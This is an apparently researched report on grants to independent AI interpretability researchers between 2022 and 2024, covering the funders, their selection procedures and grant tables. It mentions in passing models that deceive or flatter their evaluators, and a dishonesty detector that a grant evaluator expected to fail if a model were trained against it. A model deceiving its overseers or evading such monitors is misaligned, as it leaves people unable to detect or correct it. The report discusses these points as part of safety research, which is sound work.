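# Grants to independent interpretability researchers, 2022–2024, and where the researchers went

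## Who were the independent interpretability researchers, and who paid them?

Between 2022 and 2024, a few philanthropic funders paid people with no employer to study the inner workings of neural networks, the programs behind today's artificial intelligence. Most of these grants were stipends, usually of $20,000 to $100,000, which covered living expenses for about six months while the recipient did an agreed piece of research. They did not include employment benefits. Some recipients later joined Anthropic or Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Others founded organisations, entered government or left the field.

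The researchers worked on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a trained neural network rather than what it outputs. Nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network does its task well, but nobody knows how it does it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the features and algorithms a network has learned. Neel Nanda, one of its best-known researchers, compared it on the podcast AXRP (2023) to turning a compiled program, the binary that a machine runs, back into source code that a person can read.

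In this vocabulary, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and a circuit is a computation that turns some features into others. Nanda's *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a talk for a general audience, uses the example of an image classifier in which neurons for the parts of a car feed into a car detector, with weights that favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

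The funders cared about interpretability mainly for safety. An honest model and a model that tells people what they want to hear may give the same answers on every test, and Nanda argued that researchers could not tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone.

### Why one person with a rented processor could contribute

Training a leading language model in 2022 took a data centre, but much mechanistic interpretability research did not. Nanda, working independently after leaving Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer whose only task was to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Transformers are the design behind modern language models. The network was trained on a third of the possible sums. It first memorised them, and after many more passes over them it abruptly began to get the unseen ones right, which researchers call grokking.

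Nanda examined the weights and worked out what the network had learned. It turned each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, for a few values of *k*. Because angles wrap around a circle just as numbers wrap around in modular arithmetic, the network could add the two angles using trigonometric identities and pick the answer *c* that made cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) largest across those values of *k*. When Nanda deleted the parts of the network that this explanation implied were unnecessary, performance sometimes improved. Nanda also found that the circular algorithm had been forming gradually while the test scores stayed flat, before their sudden jump.

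A result like this matters mainly if findings from toy networks carry over to large ones. The main evidence that some do came from Anthropic, where researchers including Nanda found a circuit called an induction head, which looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. They found it first in two-layer models and then, Nanda told AXRP, in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. (GPT-3 had 175 billion.) One circuit is weak evidence for a general rule, and Nanda admitted to being confused about how far such findings would scale, but the finding made small models a sensible place to start.

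The practical barriers were low too. Newcomers could download trained models, and Nanda wrote a free software library, later named TransformerLens, for inspecting a model's internal values. In December 2022 he published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list for beginners graded by difficulty. He guessed that the easiest problems would take a few days to two weeks, after some preparation. Even in 2024 the most accessible introductions were scattered across blog posts and lists, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), so an outsider could read much the same material as an insider. Outsiders mostly lacked supervision, and Nanda warned in his 2022 post that research skill is especially hard to gain without a mentor.

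One method that came to matter a great deal to these researchers is missing from Nanda's 2022 list. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction spread across many of them. Researchers call this superposition, and one consequence is that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to undo the mixing. It takes the activations *x* at one point in the model, computes from them a much longer list of numbers *f*, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original activations from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

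‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

where *x̂* is the reconstruction. The first term penalises lost information, the second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A researcher then reads the passages of text that activate one entry of *f* and tries to name what they have in common, which is often possible.

The method doesn't require retraining the model under study, so one person could carry out the whole procedure on a small model. The Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund described below, paid for some of the early work, according to Linchuan Zhang in the fund's *May 2023 to March 2024* report. This included work by Hoagy Cunningham, first author of an early paper on the method. In July 2024 Nanda added a note to his old list saying that he no longer recommended it and that parts were out of date, for example because it didn't include SAEs.

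### Who they were

An independent researcher here means someone whose research is not paid for by an employer or university post. Many had just finished MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It began as SERI MATS, lasted eight weeks, and initially brought mentors and scholars together in a shared Berkeley office. The Long-Term Future Fund gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022.

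Caleb Parikh, who wrote up that grant for the fund, thought MATS offered fewer routes into a managed position than an internship inside an organisation does. Many fellows went on to stipends from the same fund instead. *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants since January 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists several examples. One anonymous scholar received $48,000 for six more months of work on alignment and interpretability. A team of four received $167,480 to continue a MATS project on detecting dishonesty from a model's internal activity.

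Other grantees were changing careers. The same list includes $5,300 for a person moving from PhD-level mathematics into AI safety, who planned to spend three months learning machine learning and replicating an interpretability paper. Another person received $43,600 for seven months of interpretability research and engineering training. Joseph Bloom, who appears in several funders' records, had done well on ARENA, a technical training course for AI safety. He received $50,000 to spend six months looking for circuits in decision transformers, models that learn to choose actions in a simple environment.

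A few had already worked at a leading lab. Nanda had been on Chris Olah's interpretability team at Anthropic, then worked alone for a period, and was about to join DeepMind when his AXRP episode came out in February 2023. "Independent researcher" accurately described both him and a mathematician trying out the field for three months, but their positions were quite different.

No list of names can be complete. Bergal and colleagues noted that 52 grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, had asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

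Salaried posts were scarce. *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, which the London company Conjecture published in November 2022 based on conversations across the field, counted "no fewer than five organizations" working on the topic: Anthropic, Conjecture, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. It gave no headcount, and reported that most of the work happened outside academia and that the number of independent researchers was hard to measure but surging. Some years later, Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and estimated that the whole field had probably been a handful of people five years before the interview and had since grown to potentially hundreds.

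Thomas Larsen, who evaluated Bloom's application for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought people generally got more done inside an organisation than alone. Larsen therefore preferred that Bloom find a job, and encouraged him to apply to several organisations. But the jobs were competitive enough that Larsen expected none of the organisations to hire him, and in that case paying him to work independently "seems great".

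### The funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is part of EA Funds, a group of funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The LTFF has large and small donors, and Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. Those grants covered every subject the fund supports, from biosecurity to forecasting. Its interpretability stipends were roughly similar in size. One was $16,300 for four months, and Bloom's was $50,000 for six.

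Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a much larger grantmaker. Its money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave mostly to organisations and universities but sometimes funded individuals directly. For example, it recommended $70,000 for Nanda's independent work on interpretability. It probably had more influence on independent researchers through the LTFF, which it helped fund, so its money partly supported LTFF grantees even if they had never applied to it.

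The FTX Future Fund distributed money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It opened in early 2022 and tried several ways of giving, including regranting, in which a donor gives individuals a budget to make grants at their own discretion. The fund ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. At the end of that year, the LTFF began requiring stronger proposals because less money was available.

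Manifund, a US charity and website, began regranting in 2023. An anonymous donor known as "D" gave $1.5 million that May, according to Longterm Wiki, an aggregator that marks the entry as unchecked. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* gives planned budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 for each regrantor, but individual grants were usually far smaller. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports 331 grants totalling $5.1 million across all subjects up to mid-2026, or about $15,000 each. The early interpretability grants listed in Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) include $25,000 for Bloom and $2,500 for Neuronpedia, then a game and later a set of interpretability tools, both in July 2023. Timaeus, a new research organisation, received $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023.

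Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, backed two more sources of grants. The first was Lightspeed Grants, a fast round run in 2023 by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong. It was open to individuals as well as organisations, and its recommendations totalled $9.62 million across all subjects (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Most of the interpretability grants to named people were between $50,000 and $90,000, including $60,000 listed as "Farnik Interpretability" and $88,900 as "Nabeshima Interpretability Study".

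The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, using a procedure called the S-process to combine the views of several evaluators. It mainly funded organisations. Its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists awards from $22,000 to $3.2 million, nearly all of them six or seven figures. An independent researcher was more likely to receive SFF money indirectly, through the LTFF, for which SFF recommended $564,000 of Tallinn's money later that year.

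Some people appear on several of these lists, so counting grants counts them more than once. In 2023, Bloom received his $50,000 from the LTFF and $25,000 through Manifund, and Lightspeed's evaluators recommended another $52,000 for his work.

### University grants, and whose money it was

Funders also paid for interpretability research at universities, sometimes in similar amounts. In August 2023 the Longtermism Fund granted $110,000 to support Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, professors at Harvard. Most of the money was for a compute cluster and for hiring graduate students or possibly postdoctoral fellows, according to Giving What We Can. The grant expanded a lab whose leaders already had salaries and colleagues, whereas a stipend of half that size might be an independent researcher's entire income. Open Philanthropy recommended far more, $15.7 million, through one programme for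 alignment research on deep learning, whose recipients included interpretability researchers at Northeastern, Concordia, Princeton, Stanford and Toronto. Adding these university grants to the stipends would greatly overstate how much independent researchers received.

The Harvard grant also shows that one payment can involve several parties. The money came from the Longtermism Fund's donors, who numbered 598 by then. Longview Philanthropy, an advisory organisation, did the research and chose the recipients. Giving What We Can handled the fund's communications, and the two professors received the grant. A phrase like "Longview's grant" refers to the organisation that made the decision, though in this case it did not supply the money.

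Some grants also passed through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money on behalf of a person or project and passes it on, often for a fee. Many donors want to give only to registered charities, for tax or legal reasons, and a person working alone is not one. SFF's 2023 lists have a separate column for the receiving charity, which was Ashgro for Timaeus and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for the London branch of MATS. Lightspeed arranged for Hack Club Bank to sponsor successful applicants who needed a sponsor. Manifund channels regrants through its own charity and asks large donors to add 5% for its costs. The LTFF was itself a sponsored project in this period, so a gift to the fund was legally a gift to Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that housed it.

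## How did the funders choose whom to support?

In the summer of 2023, someone seeking six months of funding for interpretability research could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) at any time, enter the Lightspeed round before it closed on 6 July, or look for a Manifund regrantor who liked the idea. These routes differed mainly in how many people the applicant had to convince. One was usually enough at Manifund and often nearly enough at the LTFF, although the LTFF's formal procedure made its decisions look more collective.

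### The Long-Term Future Fund: a score and a threshold

The Long-Term Future Fund gave each application to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost. According to the fund's August 2023 account, the investigator then scored the application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at the time and had ranged from 2.0 to 2.5 in the past. The scores were rough because managers mainly tried to judge whether a proposal would clear the threshold, and they took less care over the exact number when the answer was obvious.

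Investigators read the proposal, checked references and sometimes asked an outside expert. They rarely wrote down a cost-benefit calculation, and one manager guessed that this happened for 5% to 20% of grants. Another manager more often compared the proposal with an imagined grant that was only just worth making. If the proposal cost three times as much as that grant, the manager considered whether three such grants would do more good.

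Asya Bergal, the fund's departing chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023) that by default one manager evaluated each application and the chair gave a second opinion. Managers generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and the fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023. Bergal thought the fund's culture had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

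In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), the fund's managers gave somewhat different accounts of how many of them evaluated each grant. Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch, said it was usually two or three. Oliver Habryka wrote that in the vast majority of cases one manager evaluated the grant and the chair then checked it. Daniel Eth added that large grants and close calls tended to get more evaluators, which may explain part of the difference.

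When managers disagreed, they could vote. The best-documented case was a grant outside interpretability, of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites and other online infrastructure for AI safety. The investigator strongly supported it. Two managers who had looked at it in detail doubted that it met the bar, and some worried that the group had taken on too many projects and might give newcomers a poor first impression of the field. The grant was approved. In the Long-Term Future Fund's account of the vote, Zhang wrote that the fund generally leaned towards making a grant if one manager was very excited about it and the others were more neutral.

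The fund has this policy because a few successes may account for most of the good it does. Suppose nine stipends in ten lead to little and the tenth produces a method that the whole field adopts. The fund's record then depends almost entirely on having paid for the tenth, and managers seldom all like unusual work in advance. On this view, one manager's strong enthusiasm is better evidence of a possible hit than mild approval from all of them. Averaging the scores also favors strong enthusiasm. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0 and clear a threshold of 2.9, whereas three scores of 2.8 do not.

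The argument is weaker when the other managers are opposed rather than neutral, since they may have noticed a risk that the enthusiast missed. Zhang listed grants with high upside and high downside among those that divided the fund. Managers also disagreed about research that one found exciting and another thought useless for reducing the risks the fund cared about.

### What persuaded the evaluators

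Bergal and colleagues wrote at length about only fifteen of the fund's grants from this period, so the published reasoning covers a small, favourable sample. Still, several of those grants went to interpretability researchers, and the managers were unusually frank about their doubts.

Joseph Bloom had already found circuits in a decision transformer when he came to Thomas Larsen, who thought the write-up was solid. Larsen especially liked the "preference directions" that Bloom had constructed in the model's embedding space, where the model represents its inputs as lists of numbers. To Larsen, they looked like a first step towards "retargeting the search", a proposal to find the machinery a model uses to pursue goals and point it at a goal the developers choose. He added that researchers would need to understand much more about the circuits in that machinery. Few people were then doing interpretability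 on models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and Larsen considered the subject very relevant to safety.

A referee ranked Bloom among the top three participants in the ARENA training course and described Bloom as very motivated and someone who took initiative. Such evidence helps a funder choose well, but selecting people this way makes the grant's effect harder to isolate, because someone who stood out in a competitive course might have done well without the grant.

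Larsen was less sure about Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos, the MATS team working on detecting dishonesty. He asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely this team was to succeed.

The team wanted to extend a paper by Collin Burns and others, *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, which looks for a direction in a model's activations that represents whether a statement is true. The method relies on a rule of logic. The probabilities it assigns to a statement *q* and to its negation should add up to one:

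P(*q*) + P(not *q*) = 1

The four researchers proposed using two statements at a time, which gives more rules to work with. For example, the probability of "*p* and *q*" can't exceed the probability of *p*.

On the first question, Larsen expected slightly better monitoring at best. A detector like this might reveal that a model was deceiving people, but Larsen expected the detector to fail if developers then trained the model to satisfy it. A company that caught its model lying would therefore know about the problem but have no way to fix it. Larsen still saw some value in the warning, because it could strengthen the case for stopping before anyone built something more dangerous.

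In the second case, the team had done reasonable work at MATS, including starting a replication, but the application wasn't very specific and nobody on the team had an established research record. Larsen thought the ideas were reasonable but not amazing, and expected most of the benefit to come from examining the model's internals and trying again. Strong references from Burns and from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and MATS mentor, made him "a lot more excited". Judging from Larsen's notes, the team probably wouldn't have been funded without them.

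Habryka even backed a researcher whose direction he thought was probably wrong. Alexander Turner had received three LTFF grants of around $30,000 each between 2020 and 2022, and a team he led received another $115,411 in 2023. Habryka then recommended $220,000 for a year of Turner's work on interpretability and shard theory, which studies how rewards in training shape a model's inner values. He disagreed "pretty strongly" with much of Turner's research agenda, but thought Turner's grants were probably among the fund's best in recent years.

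Habryka explained that he often expected Turner's approach to be fruitless, but that Turner had done high-quality work within it and produced more insight than Habryka had expected. He thought it more important to reward work that showed a funder to be partly mistaken than work whose effects the funder could already predict. This gives a researcher some protection against a funder's fixed opinions. But outsiders can't easily check Habryka's judgment, because he said he lacked the space to explain how Turner's results had changed his mind. Habryka regretted that the formal, academic style of Turner's earlier theorems on power-seeking had led people to read too much into them, and he thought Turner regretted it too.

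Earlier research was also decisive for Jessica Rumbelow, who received $195,000 to start Leap Laboratories, an interpretability organisation. The evaluator, Matthew Gray, relied mainly on her work with Matthew Watkins at MATS, where they discovered anomalous tokens, which are odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that language models handle strangely. Gray liked that other people could easily verify and replicate such findings.

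The fund's managers also considered whether promising research could do harm. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn blog posts on steering language models into academic papers. Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The managers thought the research was good and wanted academic criticism of it, but better steering might also make models more profitable and so speed up the development of more capable ones. Zhang guessed that the fund was right to make the grant, but admitted that the managers often found such trade-offs difficult.

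Proposals near the threshold give a better idea of the ordinary competition. The Long-Term Future Fund later published fictionalised versions of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One was for a $6,000 project to replace the neurons of a sparse autoencoder with short, readable Python programs and measure how much the language model's predictions worsened. The applicant, who planned to work only at weekends, had published in leading machine-learning venues and built interpretability tools, but the proposal was still borderline.

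### Lightspeed and the S-process

Habryka also ran Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightspeed. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) complained that grant applications were needlessly complicated and that replies could take months. Donors made this worse by playing what he called "donor-chicken", each waiting to see whether somebody else would pay first.

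Lightspeed's application was meant to take one to two hours, and Lightcone held weekly calls where applicants could fill it in and ask questions. Applicants could request between $5,000 and $5 million, which was the planned budget for the whole round. Most would hear back within 30 to 60 days, but those with an urgent reason could opt into "venture grants" and get an answer within 14 days. Members of an existing Survival and Flourishing Fund programme could award these grants at once from balances they already held. Lightspeed would later raise or cut each member's budget based on how much value it judged the early grants had produced.

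About five evaluators considered the other applications. Lightcone and the funders chose them for their general reasoning and for their networks, which included many applicants and referees. Each evaluator drew a curve for every project showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. A researcher's first $50,000 might pay for essential living costs, for example, and the next $50,000 for much less. Each funder decided how much money each evaluator should control. The S-process then combined these choices in four steps:

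1. Work out how each evaluator would spend their budget if nobody else were taking part.
2. Find every dollar of a project's funding that more than one evaluator has covered, and refund the excess. If *k* evaluators cover the same dollar, each gets back (*k* − 1)/*k* of it.
3. Let each evaluator spend the refund on whatever they would fund next, again ignoring the others.
4. Repeat until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

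In an invented example, four evaluators control $1,000 each, and all of them think the top priority is to give $1,000 to a sparse autoencoder study. The S-process gives the study $1,000 in total, taking $250 from each evaluator and leaving each with $750. Simply adding up their choices would instead give the study $4,000 and leave nothing for anyone else.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
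| First choice | Autoencoder study, $1,000 | Autoencoder study, $1,000 | Autoencoder study, $1,000 | Autoencoder study, $1,000 |
| Refund | $750 | $750 | $750 | $750 |
| Second choice | Toy-model study, $750 | Toy-model study, $750 | Training course, $750 | Podcast, $750 |
| Refund | $375 | $375 | $0 | $0 |
| Third choice | Software library, $375 | Replication, $375 | | |

The autoencoder study ends with $1,000. The toy-model study, the course and the podcast end with $750 each, and the library and the replication end with $375 each. The total is still $4,000.

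Only Dev wanted to fund the podcast, and it still received $750. A project that all four evaluators liked slightly less than their other choices would have received nothing. The S-process therefore favours strong individual support over general approval. The LTFF did much the same when its managers disagreed, but in the S-process this preference comes from the algorithm, so no one has to win a vote.

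The procedure also removes much, but not all, of the reason to hold back and hope that another donor pays. If Dev had left the autoencoder study off the list, the other three would have covered it at about $333 each, and Dev would have had the full $1,000 for the podcast. Habryka described the assumptions behind the method as "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible". Funders had the final say and could change the amount they gave, or withdraw, after reading the evaluators' reasoning.

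### Manifund: one regrantor decides

A Manifund regrantor could choose a project without persuading a committee. The regrantor posted reasons on the project's public page, and Manifund approved the grant.

Kunvar Thaman's proposal, *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders*, for example, set a funding goal of $15,000 to study how the features inside a language model combine into circuits. He planned to switch off features in one layer and observe which features changed in the next. Most of the money would pay for processors to train the autoencoders, and the rest would provide a modest salary. Until then he had been paying for the work himself.

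Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor, gave $8,500, enough for computing and a very low minimum salary. He expected the project, if it succeeded, to yield perhaps ten times as much mechanistic interpretability per dollar as most other proposals he came across. His main reason, though, was that he knew from many conversations that Thaman was very smart, and doubted that this would be as apparent to other funders. Under reservations in his note, he wrote that independent alignment work without mentorship "doesn't have a fantastic track record", and hoped that the grant would help Thaman get into MATS or a similar programme. He declared no conflict of interest. Austin Chen approved the grant for Manifund in a single sentence.

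More is public about this $8,500 grant than about most LTFF grants several times its size, many of which have only a one-line description. Readers can assess Thaman's research plan, but the decisive evidence was still private, because only someone who had talked to Thaman could say whether Abramovitch was right about him.

### Speed and personal networks

The LTFF's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days. According to abergal, the mean across the fund's history was higher, at 54 days, because a few applicants waited very long. That is nearly a third of the length of a typical stipend. Zhang believed the LTFF's slowness was a key reason for Manifund's creation, and thought Manifund was faster. Parikh doubted that other established funders in the same circles were much faster than the LTFF, but comparable figures for them weren't public.

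Regrantors had an easier job in one respect because they could ignore whatever didn't interest them, while LTFF managers had to work through every application that arrived. Bergal thought the LTFF might be easier to sustain if it became a group of regrantors, but expected it would then miss many good applications from people no regrantor had noticed.

Being known still helped applicants, even though anyone could apply. Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, wrote in a reply to abergal that busy managers relied heavily on their own networks and on other people's impressions, so known applicants were much more likely to get money. Kagan had decided not to return to the fund, partly out of scepticism about moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

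Larsen's notes support part of this criticism, since references carried so much weight in them. It also seems that relatively few outsiders applied. Parikh skimmed about 200 applications and estimated that 50% to 60% of the applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community, and another 10% to 15% through training programmes such as MATS. These figures don't show how managers treated the outsiders who did apply.

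Lightspeed deliberately chose evaluators who knew many applicants, and Abramovitch's main argument for funding Thaman was that they knew each other. A newcomer to a young field may have one blog post and no publications, so a funder who didn't know them personally would have had little evidence to judge them by. Relying on acquaintance put equally able people whom no evaluator had met at a disadvantage.

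### When another funder has already said no

A funder who acts alone may also pay for a project that better-informed people have rejected. The forum post *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes this problem. Adverse selection here means that the projects still looking for money are, on average, worse than they appear, because other funders have already reviewed and rejected many of them.

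In Zhang's anonymised examples, some applicants had taken an earlier grant and produced no results and no explanation. One had presented a common line of inquiry as new, which Zhang learned only by asking a scientist in a neighbouring field. In other cases there was credible evidence of misconduct, such as plagiarism or faked data. Several donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would do so and they could do it faster. The LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

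The fund rarely published such reasons. They might be based on confidential information, and public criticism could hurt applicants or discourage others from applying. Some rejections were mistakes. In one of Zhang's cases, another funder had funded the applicant without, as far as Zhang could tell, looking into several warning signs. Zhang later concluded that none of the worries had come true.

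Adding more independent funders makes it more likely that a harmful project gets funded. Suppose five funders each have a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. For the same reason, having more funders helps a good project that most of them fail to appreciate.

Chen told Linch that Manifund had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed on only about two of its first 20 or so grants. He compared grantmaking to investing in very young companies, where one enormous success can pay for 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, objected that a bad grant, unlike a bad investment, can do harm beyond losing the money, for instance by paying a combative and unconvincing person to do public outreach.

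Chen replied with two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing. The total is +600, so funding every project works well. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each and the rest are worth nothing. The total is −1,000, so careful screening is essential. Chen believed the real world was closer to the first set.

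For small interpretability stipends, he was probably right. A failed autoencoder study mostly wastes some money and a few months of one person's time. Such research could help companies build more capable models, a risk Thaman mentioned in his own proposal, but $8,500 of it seems unlikely to do damage on the scale Kaufman had in mind. Interpretability researchers also tend to publish, so a new funder can often read and judge an applicant's earlier work. But a funder may learn of misconduct only from someone who has dealt with the applicant.

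Scott Alexander, a writer who ran his own grants programme, suggested a private channel where funders could ask each other about applicants. Zhang said the LTFF was working on something similar. Parikh said the fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had already been sharing information for about a year, although data protection rules made this difficult for most applications. Another commenter posting as Yellow pointed out that applicants might never learn what funders were saying about them, and that one person's subjective judgement could spread until nobody decided independently.

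The funders were not fully independent of one another. At a session that Linch and colleagues held in September 2023, Zhang said that Lightspeed seemed to share a number of its applicants and evaluators with the LTFF. Because of this overlap, the support Bloom won from three funders in 2023 may reflect fewer than three separate judgments.

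## How much money went to interpretability, and in what amounts?

Public grant lists include 71 interpretability grants made between January 2022 and April 2024, worth about $3.8 million in total. Under a narrower definition there are 46, worth about $2.4 million. The median grant was a little over $40,000 under both definitions. The LTFF made most of the grants.

None of the funders has published a total for interpretability, so these figures come from going through their grant lists line by line. They leave out grants that recipients asked the LTFF to keep private and nearly all grants after April 2024. They include the LTFF's second-largest interpretability grant, of $220,000, though it's unclear whether it was ever paid out.

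### Which grants count as interpretability

The lists usually have only a line or two about each grant. A strict count covers grants whose summary contains the word "interpretability" or a close relative, such as "interpretable" or "mech int". A broad count adds grants whose summary doesn't use these terms but describes research on a network's internals, such as finding circuits, probing for what a model knows, or studying modularity (how far a network divides into parts that work separately).

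The strict rule is easy to apply but sometimes gives odd results. It leaves out Joseph Bloom's $50,000 grant because the summary mentions "circuits in decision transformers" but doesn't use the word "interpretability" or "interpretable". It includes Hoagy Cunningham's first grant, which was $20,000 for preventing steganography (hidden messages) in "interpretable representations".

The largest omission from the strict total is $261,562 for research on modularity. Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin received $125,000 in May 2022 to investigate why modules form in neural networks. The LTFF gave $72,560 more in January 2023 and $64,002 in May 2023 to continue the work. This research belongs in the broad count because if researchers could split a network into modules, they could try to understand one at a time.

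Three borderline grants are in neither count. Aidan Ewart received $23,159 in March 2024 for latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training to make its behaviour safer and more robust, rather than to understand how the model works. The other two, to Garrett Baker and Liam Carroll, were for work on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, and their summaries don't mention looking inside a network. Adding all three would raise the broad total by less than $50,000.

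### The LTFF from January 2022 to April 2023

These are the 21 grants in the table that Bergal and colleagues published for this period. "Broad only" marks those outside the strict count.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2022 | Darryl Wright | $150,000 | Neurons that respond to several things; crowdsourcing alignment research | Broad only |
| Apr 2022 | Anonymous | $63,259 | PhD on interpretability of networks | Strict |
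| Apr 2022 | Nicholas Greig | $12,990 | Interpretability research | Strict |
| May 2022 | Bushnaq, McDougall and Griffin | $125,000 | Origins of modularity | Broad only |
| Jun 2022 | Anonymous | $43,600 | Interpretability research and engineering training | Strict |
| Sep 2022 | Anonymous | $48,000 | Alignment and interpretability after MATS | Strict |
| Sep 2022 | Nicky Pochinkov | $50,000 | Understanding how models work | Broad only |
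| Sep 2022 | David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi | $26,342 | Modularity | Broad only |
| Oct 2022 | Hoagy Cunningham | $20,000 | Steganography in interpretable representations | Strict |
| Jan 2023 | Lucius Bushnaq, for two people | $72,560 | Modularity | Broad only |
| Feb 2023 | Max Lamparth | $2,500 | Interpretability methods on language models | Strict |
| Feb 2023 | Joseph Bloom | $50,000 | Circuits in decision transformers | Broad only |
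| Feb 2023 | Andrei Alexandru | $11,300 | Computing for an interpretability challenge | Strict |
| Mar 2023 | David Lindner and Jeremy Scheurer | $4,300 | Attending an interpretability programme | Strict |
| Mar 2023 | Jessica Rumbelow | $195,000 | Starting an interpretability organisation | Strict |
| Mar 2023 | Hänni, Kozaronek, Laurito and Kaklamanos | $167,480 | Detecting dishonesty from a model's internals | Broad only |
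| Mar 2023 | Alexander Turner and team | $115,411 | Controlling a network's internal decisions | Broad only |
| Mar 2023 | Anonymous | $5,300 | Retraining; replicating an interpretability paper | Strict |
| Mar 2023 | Andrey Tumas | $30,000 | Theory of interpretable world models | Strict |
| Apr 2023 | Alexander Turner | $220,000 | Shard theory and mechanistic interpretability | Strict |
| Apr 2023 | Joshua Reiners | $16,300 | Interpretable directions in a small language model | Strict |

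The strict count includes 13 grants totaling $672,549, with a median of $20,000. The broad count includes 21 grants totaling $1,429,342, with a median of $48,000. Interpretability received about 5% of the $13.0 million that the fund recommended in these sixteen months by the strict count, or 11% by the broad count.

The strict list includes grants that were not stipends for independent research. Lindner and Scheurer received $4,300 to take part in REMIX, a programme run by Redwood Research, and Rumbelow received $195,000 for a year of seed funding for a company. In the broad list, only part of Wright's $150,000 was for interpretability, because the grant also covered a project about recruiting volunteers for alignment research in general.

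Turner's $220,000 makes up a third of the strict total, but the LTFF had approved it and not paid it when the report came out. The report lists two other grants with the same status. One of them, $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish's new organisation, appears again in the fund's next list, dated July 2023. Turner's grant and the third, $10,840 for a workshop on AI consciousness, are missing from that list. The LTFF may never have paid Turner's grant, or it may not have listed every late payment twice. Without Turner's grant, the strict total for the period would be $452,549 and the broad total $1,209,342.

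The amounts aren't always reliable either. Bergal's notes on a retreat for the winners of an alignment contest give the grant as $54,543, while the table lists $72,000. For the interpretability grants that have both a longer write-up and a table entry, the amounts match.

### The LTFF from May 2023 to April 2024

The Long-Term Future Fund's next report covers May 2023 to March 2024, although the accompanying list of grants runs into April. It contains 41 more interpretability grants, counted by the same rules.

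| Date | Strict count | Added by the broad count |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | None | Jonathan Ng $32,650; Avery Griffin $32,000; Lucius Bushnaq $32,002 |
| Jun 2023 | Anonymous $63,242; Jay Bailey $50,000 | Guillaume Corlouer $6,800 |
| Jul 2023 | Sviatoslav Chalnev $35,000 | Anonymous $4,309 |
| Aug 2023 | Cindy Wu $5,004; Bilal Chughtai $48,084; Bryce Meyer $50,000; Nathaniel Monson $70,000 | None |
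| Sep 2023 | Ross Nordby $40,000 | None |
| Oct 2023 | Bilal Chughtai $42,460; Matthias Dellago $25,907; Zachary Furman $40,000; Team Shard $30,000; Aidan Ewart $7,929 | Logan Smith $40,000; Nicky Pochinkov $71,695; Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski $27,892; Hoagy Cunningham $35,923 |
| Nov 2023 | Anonymous $48,423; anonymous $48,000 | None |
| Dec 2023 | Brian Tan $61,460; Thomas Kwa $75,000 | None |
| Month not given | Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 | None |
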